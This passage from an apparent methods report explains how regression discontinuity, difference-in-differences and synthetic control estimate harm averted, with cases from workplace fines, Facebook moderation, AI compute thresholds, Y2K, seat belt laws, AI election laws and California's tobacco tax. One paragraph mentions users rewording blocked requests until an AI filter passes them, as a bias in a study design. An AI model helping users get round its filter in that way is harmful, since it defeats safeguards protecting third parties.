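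If people know the cut-off and can influence their own number, those just below it may be there on purpose. Suppose firms with good lawyers had bargained their penalties down to $39,000. The cases just below the cut-off would then include an unusually large share of such firms and would no longer be comparable to the cases just above. A density test checks for this by looking for an abrupt change in the number of cases at the cut-off. Johnson found no significant change, as expected given that OSHA had not published the cut-offs. The test can miss manipulation that moves cases both ways across the cut-off, for example if inspectors raised some penalties above it and lowered an equal number below it.

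Johnson also ran two placebo tests. In the first, cut-offs at arbitrary amounts produced no effect. The second used the period before 2009, when only two regions had the $40,000 rule, and the effect appeared in those regions but not in the others. The second test is especially useful because it counts against any other explanation that would apply to $40,000 penalties in every region.

The draft also has evidence on injuries, which a count of violations doesn't measure. In the three years after a penalty above the cut-off, OSHA made 47% fewer inspections in response to deaths or other very serious accidents at nearby workplaces. In the published version, Johnson (2020) estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Those inspections would cost about $714,000, based on the average of $3,400 per inspection in the lottery study.

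The effect may not be the same elsewhere. Only about 1% of inspections in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) led to penalties above the cut-offs, so the study provides little evidence about publicity for minor offences. It also found no improvement at workplaces in areas with weak unions.

### Facebook comments near the deletion score

Online platforms create cut-offs of this kind whenever software scores a post and acts on the score. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied a Facebook classifier that scores comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the person who wrote it. The researchers used 412 million comments by American adults from June to August 2022. The design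 was fuzzy because user reports and other systems also affected which comments Facebook removed.

Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced the average number of hidden or deleted comments over the next week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the cut-off. The drop lasted at least four weeks, although by then people were commenting about as often as before. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the same thread, but only in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour.

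As a placebo test, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the analysis on behaviour before the comment in question and found no significant jumps. The main limit is that comments just below the deletion score were already hidden, so the study measures the effect of deleting a comment instead of hiding it. It also leaves out the most direct benefit of deletion, that fewer people read the comment.

An AI company whose filter blocks requests that score above a threshold could run the same analysis on its own records. It would compare users whose first risky request scored just above the threshold with users whose first risky request scored just below, and see what each group asked for next. It should use only first requests because people who reword a blocked request until it passes would cluster just below the threshold. The company would avoid the ethical problem of a holdout, since it would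 not switch the filter off for anyone. But its records would show only what users asked for afterwards, not the harm that the blocked answers would have caused.

### Compute thresholds for AI models

A compute threshold is a legal cut-off set by the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that lawmakers use training compute because it roughly tracks what a model can do and developers can estimate it before training begins.

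*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws as of June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, puts the European Union's main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models above it must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can also apply these duties to developers of models below the threshold. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and their main duties apply only if the developer's revenue was at least $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the New York act instead set a condition of $100 million in training costs.

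A regression discontinuity needs many models close to one of these thresholds, and there are few. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly known models at or above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP up to about mid-2025, with numerical estimates for 25 of them. Nine are between the EU threshold and twice that amount. The list leaves out models below the threshold, but Epoch AI gives figures elsewhere for two that used more than half that amount, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. It also counts 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out being above it. Five models on the list are within a factor of two of the American threshold, and only one of them, Claude Opus 4, is above it.

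Suppose half the models just below a threshold come with a published safety document, and the law raises the share to 90% among models just above it. Detecting even that large a difference would take about 17 models on each side, according to the sample-size formula for trials. A regression discontinuity needs more because it also has to estimate the trend on each side.

The number of models above the thresholds is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of these will be too far above the threshold to be of much use for the comparison. More mid-sized models will probably appear near the old thresholds as the largest training runs grow, but by then the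 results would be less applicable to the most capable models.

Analysts also cannot be certain which side of the threshold a model is on. When developers do not publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores, and in a check against known figures these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is wider than the band of models an analyst would want to compare. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, above it. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, while CSIS, also citing Epoch AI, counts it among the models above 10²⁶. Errors like these mix covered and uncovered models on both sides of the threshold, which makes any jump there harder to detect.

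Definitions of compute also vary. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A regulator could solve both problems by collecting exact figures under one definition, but outside researchers would need access to those figures.

Developers also choose how much compute to use, and unlike the firms that OSHA fined, they know where the threshold is. Kumar and Manning note that the rules could make releasing models above the thresholds less attractive. A company that stays just below a threshold to avoid the duties may care more or less about safety than one that crosses it. Comparing the two would then make a difference between the companies look like an effect of the law.

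Timing reduces the usable sample further. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and Kumar and Manning point out that they may not apply to models already on the market. All nine models just above the EU threshold came out before then, so they are more useful for a placebo test than for measuring the law's effect. Pooling models from different years can also mislead, because a new model just below the threshold may be more capable than an older one just above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have been worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months.

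A developer with one model above the threshold has to write a safety framework, and may use the same staff and tests for its smaller models. This spillover would make its models below the threshold safer too, so the difference in safety between models just above and just below it would understate the law's effect. Comparing models from different companies avoids some of the spillover, but a company with $500 million in revenue differs from a start-up in many other ways. Even a perfect comparison would measure only the combined effect of the law's duties, because they all begin at the same threshold.

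The most serious obstacle is measuring the harm each model causes. Victims of a cyberattack rarely know which model the attacker used, if any, and an attacker may use several. The state laws mainly cover catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If no model near the threshold has caused one, the difference in harm between models just above and just below it is zero whether or not the law works.

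### What could be measured at the line

Researchers could still measure what developers do, such as whether they published a safety document for each model near the line, how long they tested it before release and whether outsiders took part. They could also give models on both sides the same dangerous requests and compare how often each one complies. A jump in these measures at the line would suggest that the law changed behaviour, but estimating the harm averted would need separate evidence that the behaviour prevents harm. Incident reports are a poor measure because the law requires them only above the line, so they could jump there even if incidents were equally common on both sides.

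Crowding is worth measuring for its own sake. An analyst could count the new models between half the EU threshold and the threshold, and those between the threshold and twice the threshold, before and after August 2025. If the two bands would normally hold equal numbers and 12 new models appeared in them, at least 10 would have to fall below the threshold for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Smaller models are usually more common, so the split before August 2025 would be a better baseline than an equal one.

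If developers did keep their training compute just below the threshold, harm could fall or rise. Some might release less capable models than they had planned, which could avert harm. Others might use better algorithms to reach the same capability with less compute, and their models would then be just as dangerous but exempt from the duties meant to make them safer. Testing the capabilities of models just below the threshold would help show which had happened.

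## Comparing places that acted at different times

If neither a lottery nor a cut-off decides who receives a response, analysts can compare places that heeded a warning with places that did not. The simplest comparison uses only what happened afterwards, as in the debate over the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Experts predicted widespread computer failures and severe economic damage. Governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with only minor problems.

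Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of this money was wasted, because places that did little had few failures too. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, but no serious failures occurred there. Small businesses that had not prepared also reopened with few problems. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor failures, but thinks that most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

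This argument uses Italy's failures to estimate what Australia's would have been without the spending. Critics say Italy is a poor stand-in, for several reasons.

Dependence on computers is a possible confounder. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that smaller organisations had simpler problems and could write invoices by hand while they fixed them, and that the same was true of some countries. Quiggin finds this plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. Less advanced countries also relied more on old mainframes, so they should have suffered most if the usual account of the bug was right.

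Spillover is harder to dismiss. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, software patches went out worldwide and protected people who had done nothing. Quiggin replies that if engineers needed to check vast numbers of devices one by one, as the experts had claimed, shared fixes can't have mattered much. He also asks why Australia, unlike Italy, did not wait for other countries' fixes.

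Suppose two countries would each have had 1,000 serious failures without any response. Patches prevent 950 in each, and one country's own checks prevent another 40. The countries then have 10 and 50 failures. Comparing them would suggest that the response averted 40 failures, but it averted 990 in one country and 950 in the other. If patches did reach everyone, Quiggin's comparison measures only what a country gained from its own extra checks, so we can't use it to judge whether the original warning was baseless. Waiting for other countries' patches would also not have worked if every country had done it.

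Italy may also have done more than its critics thought. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* says a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million for Italian government spending covered only the running costs of the coordinating body.

The comparison is most convincing for ordinary systems. In American surveys that Quiggin cites, over 70% of companies said they had had Y2K glitches before the new year, and the public noticed almost none of them. Fixing faults as they appeared evidently worked for those companies. The comparison is much weaker for critical systems, because even Italy repaired some of them.

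### Subtracting the earlier difference

The new millennium arrived only once, so nobody could check whether Italy and Australia had similar failure rates beforehand. When counts from before the response do exist, analysts can use difference-in-differences:

harm averted = fall in harm where people acted − fall in harm where they did not.

For the two towns described earlier, this gave 40 − 20 = 20 incidents averted by the safety law. Comparing each town with its own past removes the effect of any permanent difference between them, such as icier roads. Subtracting the second town's decrease in incidents removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as a recession.

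The result still depends on parallel trends. The places can start at different levels, but then the analyst has to decide whether harm would have changed by the same number or by the same percentage in both places without the response. Suppose harm falls from 200 incidents to 150 where people acted and from 100 to 80 where they didn't. If harm would have fallen by 20 incidents in both places, the first place would have had 180 without the response, so the response averted 30. If it would have fallen by 20% in both, the first place would have had 160, so the response averted 10. The analyst should choose between these before seeing the results. The choice matters less when the places start at similar levels.

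Analysts can't test the parallel trends assumption directly, but they can check whether outcomes in the places followed similar trends before any of them acted. *Not a Sip*, a study of zero-tolerance laws and road deaths, compared the characteristics of counties with and without the laws, looked for differences in trend before the laws began, and allowed for separate state trends. It found no significant effect on deaths, although the estimates were imprecise.

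An event study is a common check that estimates a separate effect for each year before and after the response. The estimates for the earlier years serve as a placebo test and can also reveal anticipation. For example, *Recreational Cannabis Legalization and Traffic Fatality Rates in the United States, 2005-2024* used the years before legalisation for both purposes. It estimated that traffic death rates were 4.2% higher in the year of legalisation and 6.1% higher by the fourth year after. The study also distinguished the date of legalisation from the date when shops began selling cannabis, since either could count as the start.

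If only one place acts, an analyst can use synthetic control, which compares it with a weighted average of other places. Often, though, many places adopt the same response in different years.

### Why staggered adoption can mislead

Analysts call this pattern staggered adoption. It has a real advantage, because a recession that hits every state in 1990 can't explain falls in harm that follow each state's own law by a year. The usual way to combine all the places and years is a two-way fixed-effects regression:

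Y = α + λ + βD + ε.

Y is the harm in a given place and year, α is a constant for each place, and λ is a constant for each year. D is 1 if the response is in force and 0 if not, and ε is the remaining variation. β is meant to be the effect of the response, so the estimated harm averted is −β.

With two places and two years, this regression gives the same answer as the subtraction above. When places adopt the response at different times, it gives a weighted average of all the possible comparisons between two groups over two periods (Goodman-Bacon 2019, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing*). The regression compares places whose status changes with places whose status stays the same (CRAN, *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*). The second group includes places that adopted the response years earlier and may still be changing because of it.

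Suppose places A and B would each have 20 incidents every year without a law. A's law starts in year 1 and prevents 2 incidents in its first year and 6 in its second. B's law starts in year 2 and prevents 2 incidents that year.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in A | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Incidents in B | 20 | 20 | 18 |

Between years 1 and 2, incidents fall by 2 in B and by 4 in A. Using A as B's comparison gives −2 − (−4) = +2, so B's law seems to add 2 incidents when it prevented 2. Parallel trends hold in this example. The error comes from assuming that B would have had A's further fall of 4 without its own law, when A's law caused that fall.

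The regression also uses the valid comparison between years 0 and 1, when only A had a law, which gives −2. It weights −2 and +2 equally, so β is zero, even though the two laws together prevented 10 incidents. If A's law had instead cut harm by 8 in its second year, it would have been more effective, but β would be +1, implying that the laws increased harm.

*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) explains the problem through the weights in the regression. The regression estimate is a weighted sum of the effects in each place and year, and some of the weights can be negative. In the example, the weights are 1 for A's first year, −½ for A's second and ½ for B's first. The estimate is 1 × (−2) − ½ × (−6) + ½ × (−2) = 0, so the large benefit in A's second year counts against the law.

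If A's law had cut harm by 2 in both years, the regression would have correctly estimated the effect as −2. The error arises because effects grow or otherwise vary. The effects of responses to warnings often grow, as those of tobacco control did.

### Repairing the comparison

Goodman-Bacon's decomposition lists each two-group comparison in the regression with its weight. In the example above, it would show that the misleading comparison gets half the weight. It identifies the problem but does not provide a better estimate.

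An estimator by Callaway and Sant'Anna uses only comparisons with places that have not yet acted. For each group of places that adopted in the same year, and for each later year, it calculates

effect = change in harm since the last year before adoption − change over the same years in places still without the response.

It then averages these effects using weights that are never negative. With only A and B, it can estimate only the effect in A's first year, because both places have laws by year 2. If a third place, C, never adopts a law and has 20 incidents every year, comparisons with C give effects of −2 and −6 for A and −2 for B. The average is −3.3 incidents for each year that a place had a law, which is correct.

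This method needs places that have not adopted the response, and a popular response soon leaves few of them. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, gives the example of standing orders that let people obtain naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, without an individual prescription. In 2013, 2 states (counting Washington DC as a state) had such a policy. By 2017, 44 did, leaving only 7 for comparison.

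Another repair, called imputation, estimates the constants for places and years using only observations from places that had not yet acted, including those that never did. The analyst uses these constants to predict the harm that each place that acted would have had without the response, then subtracts the harm that occurred. The cannabis study used this method.

The flaw in the older regression affects some published results, but not most. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. Switching to a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's reversed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to imputation did so in 12.0%. Many of these reversals occurred because estimates of small effects crossed zero by chance. Hull estimates the probability of the older regression giving a statistically significant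 result with the wrong sign as 2.4% by one method and 0.7% by the other. The newer methods are less precise, with standard errors 40% larger on average for methods like Callaway and Sant'Anna's and 9% larger for imputation.

Reversals were more frequent in business research. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, found them in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. They were concentrated in a few papers, in data where units enter and leave, and in designs where every unit eventually received the treatment. An older estimate is therefore more trustworthy if many of the places studied never acted.

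All of these repairs assume parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to relax that assumption. One approach, by Rambachan and Roth, is to calculate how far the trends would have to diverge to change the conclusion, and compare that with earlier divergences. Suppose that before the safety law, yearly changes in the two towns never differed by more than 8 incidents. If they would have differed by at most 8 without the law, the law averted between 12 and 28 incidents. If they could have differed by as much as 16, the range is 4 to 36. The law would have had no effect only if the difference would have been 20, two and a half times the largest on record. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

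*Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) cites a 2018 study by Manski and Pepper that used a related method to study right-to-carry laws, which make it easier to carry a concealed gun. According to *Estimating the Effect of US Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide* (2024), an influential 1997 staggered-adoption study by Lott and Mustard found that the laws reduced crime. Later researchers, who had longer records and more states to compare, found strong evidence that the laws increase crime overall.

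### Seat belt laws, re-estimated

American states adopted seat belt laws over more than a decade, starting in December 1984. A primary law lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under a secondary law, they can issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else. In 2003 Cohen and Einav used a two-way fixed-effects regression to estimate that primary laws reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5.9% and secondary laws by 4.0%.

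In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis, added 22 years of data and tried newer estimators, including one by Sun and Abraham that also avoids using already-treated places as comparisons. The table converts their estimates into percentage reductions in the death rate per mile travelled.

| Analysis | Secondary laws | Primary laws |
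|---|---|---|
| Older regression, 1983–1997 | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Older regression, 1983–2019 | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Sun and Abraham, 1983–2019 | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Sun and Abraham, 1983–1990 | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna, 1983–2019 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Sun and Abraham, 1983–2019, counting a secondary law as over once a primary law replaces it | 3.3% | 7.4% |

With data up to 2019, changing the estimator cut the estimated effect of secondary laws from 3.8% to 1.4%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates for primary laws were much more robust. They were significant at the 5% level in every period except 1983–1990, which had little data after the laws began.

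Secondary laws may still reduce deaths despite the smaller figure, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about a 5% reduction to a 2% increase, which includes Cohen and Einav's original 4%. The comparison group may also have skewed the estimate. Nine states never had a secondary law, but eight of them had adopted primary laws by the end of 1990. If primary laws were saving lives in those states, comparing them with secondary-law states would make secondary laws look worse than they were. When Anderson and colleagues used data only up to 1990, they could compare with states that had no seat belt law at all, and the estimate was still only 1.8%. But coding the same laws differently restores most of the effect, as the last row of the table shows.

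Other checks support the result for primary laws. Death rates showed no sign of diverging in the years before adoption. The reduction grew from about 5% in the first year to about 8% after four or more years, and growth of this kind can bias the older regression. Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists, which a general improvement in road safety should also have reduced, did not change detectably. This is only a rough placebo test, because drivers who feel safer in a seat belt might drive less carefully and endanger pedestrians, which could hide such an improvement.

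Anderson and colleagues found no clear sign that deaths fell further when states upgraded from a secondary to a primary law, in the estimates that isolate these upgrades. This is puzzling if primary laws work much better than secondary ones. States that went straight to a primary law may have differed in other ways, perhaps by enforcing it more strictly, so a state considering an upgrade shouldn't count on the full 5% to 9%.

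### State laws on AI in elections

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) applied the older regression to laws about AI. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 American states passed laws that ban certain AI-generated election content or require campaigns to label it. The researchers collected website text, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. They used detection software to score how much of each campaign's content was AI-generated, from 0 to 1.

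The regression tested whether candidates used less AI once their state's law was in force, compared with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. It covered 7,176 candidacies, and 14 states changed status during the period. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because AI content was becoming more common everywhere. The average score among candidates for lower houses of state legislatures rose from 0.057 in 2024 to 0.076 in 2025.

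Across all offices, the estimated effect was −0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023, so there was no clear difference. For federal candidates it was −0.035, with an interval from −0.064 to −0.005. State and municipal candidates showed no significant difference. Gueorguieva and colleagues do not call the federal result causal. They describe their estimates as differences among candidates whose AI use they could measure, and "not evidence that the laws caused candidates to change their behavior".

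That caution is justified. The two-way fixed-effects regression can use states such as Texas, whose law dates from 2019, as comparisons for states that acted later. If the effects of these laws grow as campaigns learn about them, the estimates could be too small or even have the wrong sign. The checks that Gueorguieva and colleagues describe do not include an estimator designed for staggered adoption.

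A more basic weakness of the federal estimate is that 938 of the 956 federal candidates in the elections the study set out to cover ran in 2024. If all of a state's federal candidates ran on the same day, its law covered either all of them or none, so the state provides no before-and-after comparison. The estimate must therefore depend on the few states that also held a special election at another time. Standard errors can be much too small when so few states change status, so the narrow confidence interval may be misleading. Testing three levels of office separately also gives about a 14% chance that at least one will appear significant when no law has any effect.

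The federal estimate is also suspiciously large. House candidates in 2024 had an average score of 0.062. If the regression used the same scale, as it seems to have, a drop of 0.035 would mean that the laws eliminated more than half of all detectable AI content. That would be surprising, because nearly all the laws cover only deceptive content, such as a fake video of an opponent, and leave campaigns free to write speeches or draw posters with AI. On the same scale, the pooled interval for all offices runs from the removal of nearly all AI content to an increase of about 40%, which is too wide to show that the laws had no effect.

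A separate regression in the same study gave the opposite result. Candidates under labelling laws used an estimated 5.7% more AI content than candidates under no law, and those under bans used an estimated 14.8% more. This regression controlled less strictly for differences between states, so the result may simply mean that states where campaigns use more AI are more likely to pass such laws.

Even a precise estimate of the change in total AI content would not measure the harm these laws are meant to prevent. If 2% of AI content is deceptive and a law eliminates all of it, the total falls by only 2%, which is too small a change for a study of this size to detect. A law could also reduce only harmless uses of AI and still look successful by this measure. The study did not analyse video. To estimate harm averted, researchers would need to count deceptive items and, ideally, measure how many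 voters they misled.

A better comparison would use the timing set by the laws themselves. Many apply only for a set period before an election, often 90 days, and the study's posts from X go back five months. Researchers could count deceptive posts before and after the 90-day period begins in states with such a law, and compare the change with that in states without one over the same dates. Each state would then have its own baseline from the same campaign, including for federal races. Campaigns might stop posting deceptive content before the period begins, or post more of it to beat the deadline, so researchers should also check the preceding weeks for either change.

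## Synthetic control for a law in a single jurisdiction

Sometimes only one state or country acts on a warning, and no other place is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Synthetic control builds a comparison from several places that did not act. The analyst looks for a weighted average of these places whose past harm matches that of the place that acted, then follows this average forward to estimate the harm without the response. Economists introduced the method in 2003 to study the cost of terrorism in Spain's Basque Country. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, count more than 5,000 uses since then.

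### Building the comparison

The analyst lists the places that could enter the average, which researchers call donors, and removes any that passed a similar law or were affected by this one. A computer then finds the weights that best reproduce the treated place's record before the law, with the constraints that no weight is negative and that they sum to one. The weighted average of the donors' later figures is the estimate of Y(0), and subtracting the harm that occurred from it gives the estimated harm averted.

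Suppose a state passes a safety law at the start of year 4 and three other states do not. The table gives yearly incidents per million people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 50 | 46 | 44 | 33 |
| Donor A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Donor B | 35 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Donor C | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B | 50 | 46 | 44 | 39 |

A weight of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B reproduces the first three years exactly, so C gets no weight. In year 4 the same weights give 39, so the law averted an estimated 39 − 33 = 6 incidents per million. Using the plain average of all three donors in a difference-in-differences between years 3 and 4 would have given about 9, because the rate in C was rising.

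An exact match is rare in real data, so the computer looks for the closest one. In the notation of Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, it chooses the weights w to minimise

√[ Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)² ].

Xₕ₁ is the value of characteristic h in the treated place, and Xₕⱼ is its value in donor j. The characteristics usually include harm in some earlier years and other things that predict it, such as income. vₕ sets how much it matters to match characteristic h. Analysts often let the computer choose these values too, so that the weighted average tracks harm before the law as closely as possible. Then, for each year t after the law,

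harm averted = Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ − Y₁ₜ,

where Y₁ₜ is the harm in the treated place and Yⱼₜ the harm in donor j.

The limits on the weights keep the comparison from extrapolating far outside the data. Ordinary regression also uses a weighted sum of the donors, but its weights can be negative. In a study of German reunification that Abadie describes, the regression estimate of West Germany without reunification gave Greece a weight of −9% and Portugal a weight of −8%. Synthetic control gave positive weights to five countries, the largest being 42% for Austria. Readers who know those five economies can judge whether the mixture is sensible.

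Parallel trends can fail if a confounder matters more in some years than in others. For example, growing concern about health might reduce smoking faster in a state with many graduates. Synthetic control can allow for this. If a weighted average of other places has matched the treated place through many years of rises and falls, it probably has a similar mix of such confounders, because otherwise the two would have diverged. A match over three years, as in the example, is much weaker evidence of that similarity.

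### California's Proposition 99

In November 1988 Californian voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for health programmes and anti-smoking campaigns. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated the law's effect on cigarette packs sold per head, using state records from 1970 to 2000.

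The rest of the country was a poor comparison for California. Cigarette sales per head were similar in the early 1970s, but by 1988 they were about 27% higher outside California. Some other states also had their own tobacco programmes, so Abadie and colleagues excluded Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida. They also excluded the District of Columbia and the seven states that raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents a pack between 1989 and 2000 (Alaska, Hawaii, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, New York and Washington). That left 38 states as donors. The study stops in 2000 because many more states adopted anti-tobacco measures around then.

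Synthetic California is a weighted average of other states. It was chosen to match California on cigarette prices, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The best match was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut. In 1988, cigarette sales were 91.6 packs per person in synthetic California and 90.1 in the real one, while the average for the 38 donor states was 114.2.

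After 1988, cigarette sales fell much faster in California than in the synthetic control. By 2000 they were about 26 packs per head below the synthetic figure. From 1989 to 2000 the gap averaged almost 20 packs per head, a reduction of about 25%.

The estimated gap includes the effect of the tax and of anything else California did after 1988 that the donor states did not. The state's cities and towns passed about 140 laws for smoke-free restaurants after Proposition 99, and in 1994 the state banned smoking in enclosed workplaces. The gap is in packs sold, not illness. The sales figures come from tax receipts, so an increase in smuggling would look like a decrease in smoking, but Abadie and colleagues argue that only a massive increase in smuggling could explain a gap this large.

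### Ranking the result against placebo laws

With one treated state, the usual formulas for statistical significance don't work well, so Abadie and colleagues used a placebo test. For each of the 38 donor states, they pretended the state had passed the law in 1988, built a synthetic version of it from the other states, and measured the gap between the two.

Some donors were impossible to match. New Hampshire had the highest sales per head in every year before 1989, so no average of other states could reproduce its record. A large gap there after 1988 says nothing about how often a well-matched state shows one. Abadie and colleagues therefore compared states by the ratio

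average squared gap after the law / average squared gap before the law.

Before the law, California's average squared gap was about 3, or a typical gap of 1.7 packs. Afterwards the average squared gap was about 130 times as large, or a typical gap of roughly 20 packs. No other state had a ratio that high, so California ranked first of 39.

The p-value is the treated place's rank divided by the number of places in the ranking. For California it is 1/39, or 0.026. The smallest possible p-value is therefore one over the number of places, however large the effect, and reaching the usual 5% standard takes at least 20 places, including the treated one. Removing badly matched donors makes the comparison fairer but raises the smallest possible p-value. When Abadie and colleagues kept only the 19 donors that they could match almost as well as California, California still had the largest fall, but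 the p-value was 1/20, or 5%. A newer test, in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024), leaves out two places at a time to get finer p-values from small samples.

The ranking would be an exact significance test if a lottery had decided which state got the law. But voters decided, and voters who approve a tobacco tax may already be giving up smoking faster than people elsewhere. The p-value of 0.026 shows that California's fall in smoking was unusual among the states, but the ranking alone can't show that the law caused it.

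### How the estimate can go wrong

A poor match before the law is the easiest fault to see, because the chart's lines for the jurisdiction and its synthetic control are already apart. Part of any gap after the law is then left over from before it. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method in such cases.

A close match to the past is weaker evidence when the earlier record is short. Suppose the analyst has only one year of data from before the law, when the treated place had 50 incidents. The donors normally have about 40, but some had a bad year and also reached 50. An average of those donors matches the treated place perfectly, then falls back to about 40 the next year. If the treated place stays at 50, the law appears to have added 10 incidents. Pickett and colleagues tested this problem with simulated data in which they knew the true effect. When they used whichever of nine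 versions of the method best matched the past, they most often got the most accurate of the nine estimates, but the third most common result was the least accurate. A better check is to choose the weights without using the last few years before the law, then see whether the weighted average still tracks the treated place in those years.

The chart does not show whether a donor is contaminated. Contamination can make an effect look smaller. Fichtenberg and Glantz had earlier used a regression to estimate that Proposition 99 reduced sales by about 14 packs per head by 1997, while the synthetic control estimate for that year is 24. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the regression's comparison group, which was the rest of the country, including states that had copied California. Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. If Californians had begun buying cigarettes in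 Nevada, sales there would have risen. Nevada makes up 23.4% of the synthetic control, so every 10 extra packs per head there would have added 2.3 packs to the gap. Studies cited by Abadie and colleagues found few such purchases, because most Californians live far from cheaper cigarettes. An analyst who suspects a donor can drop it, but the match will be worse.

The result may also depend on a single donor. In the example with three donors, if a recession in B had cut its incidents in year 4 from 30 to 20, the weighted average would have been 35, and the law would have seemed to avert 2 incidents instead of 6. Repeating the analysis with each donor dropped in turn reveals this dependence. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) offers some reassurance about Proposition 99. It matched California only on past sales, and New Hampshire, which had no weight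 in the original study, became one of the most influential states, yet the average gap was still 19.8 packs.

Analysts can search through many possible specifications for a significant result. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, simulated laws that had no effect and tried seven common ways of choosing which past outcomes to match. At least one of the seven gave a false positive at the 5% level up to 14% of the time with 12 earlier periods, and about 13% of the time with 400. Matching on many past outcomes reduced the problem when there were many earlier periods. Ferman and colleagues suggest reporting several versions and running one test that combines them.

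Some of these choices are easy to overlook. Pickett and colleagues note that the standard R and Stata packages set the importance values vₕ differently by default, and Stata's default performed worse in their simulations. The estimates also changed with how researchers coded categories such as education level. The spread across 60 equivalent codings was as large as 55% of the outcome's standard deviation.

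Synthetic control offers one protection against searching for a preferred result: the weights depend only on data from before the law, so an analyst can publish them before it takes effect. Even an honest analysis will miss an effect no larger than the outcome's usual fluctuations in the treated place. Abadie recommends smoothing volatile series first, and using an earlier start date if people may have responded before the law took effect.

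### Augmented and difference-in-differences versions

Two refinements deal with an imperfect match. Suppose that before the law, the state always had 4 more incidents a year than the best weighted average of donors, and that in year 4 the state had 33 incidents and the average was 39. Ordinary synthetic control ignores the earlier difference and estimates that the law averted 6 incidents.

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, correct for the difference with a regression among the donors:

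estimated Y(0) = weighted average of donors + (prediction for the treated place − weighted average of predictions for donors).

If donors with one more incident in the past tend to have half an incident more in year 4, the correction is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Y(0) is then 41, and the law averted 8 incidents. The correction is equivalent to allowing some negative weights, so it weakens the protection against extrapolation. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the original ones. *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) notes that a longer earlier record tends to reduce the method's error.

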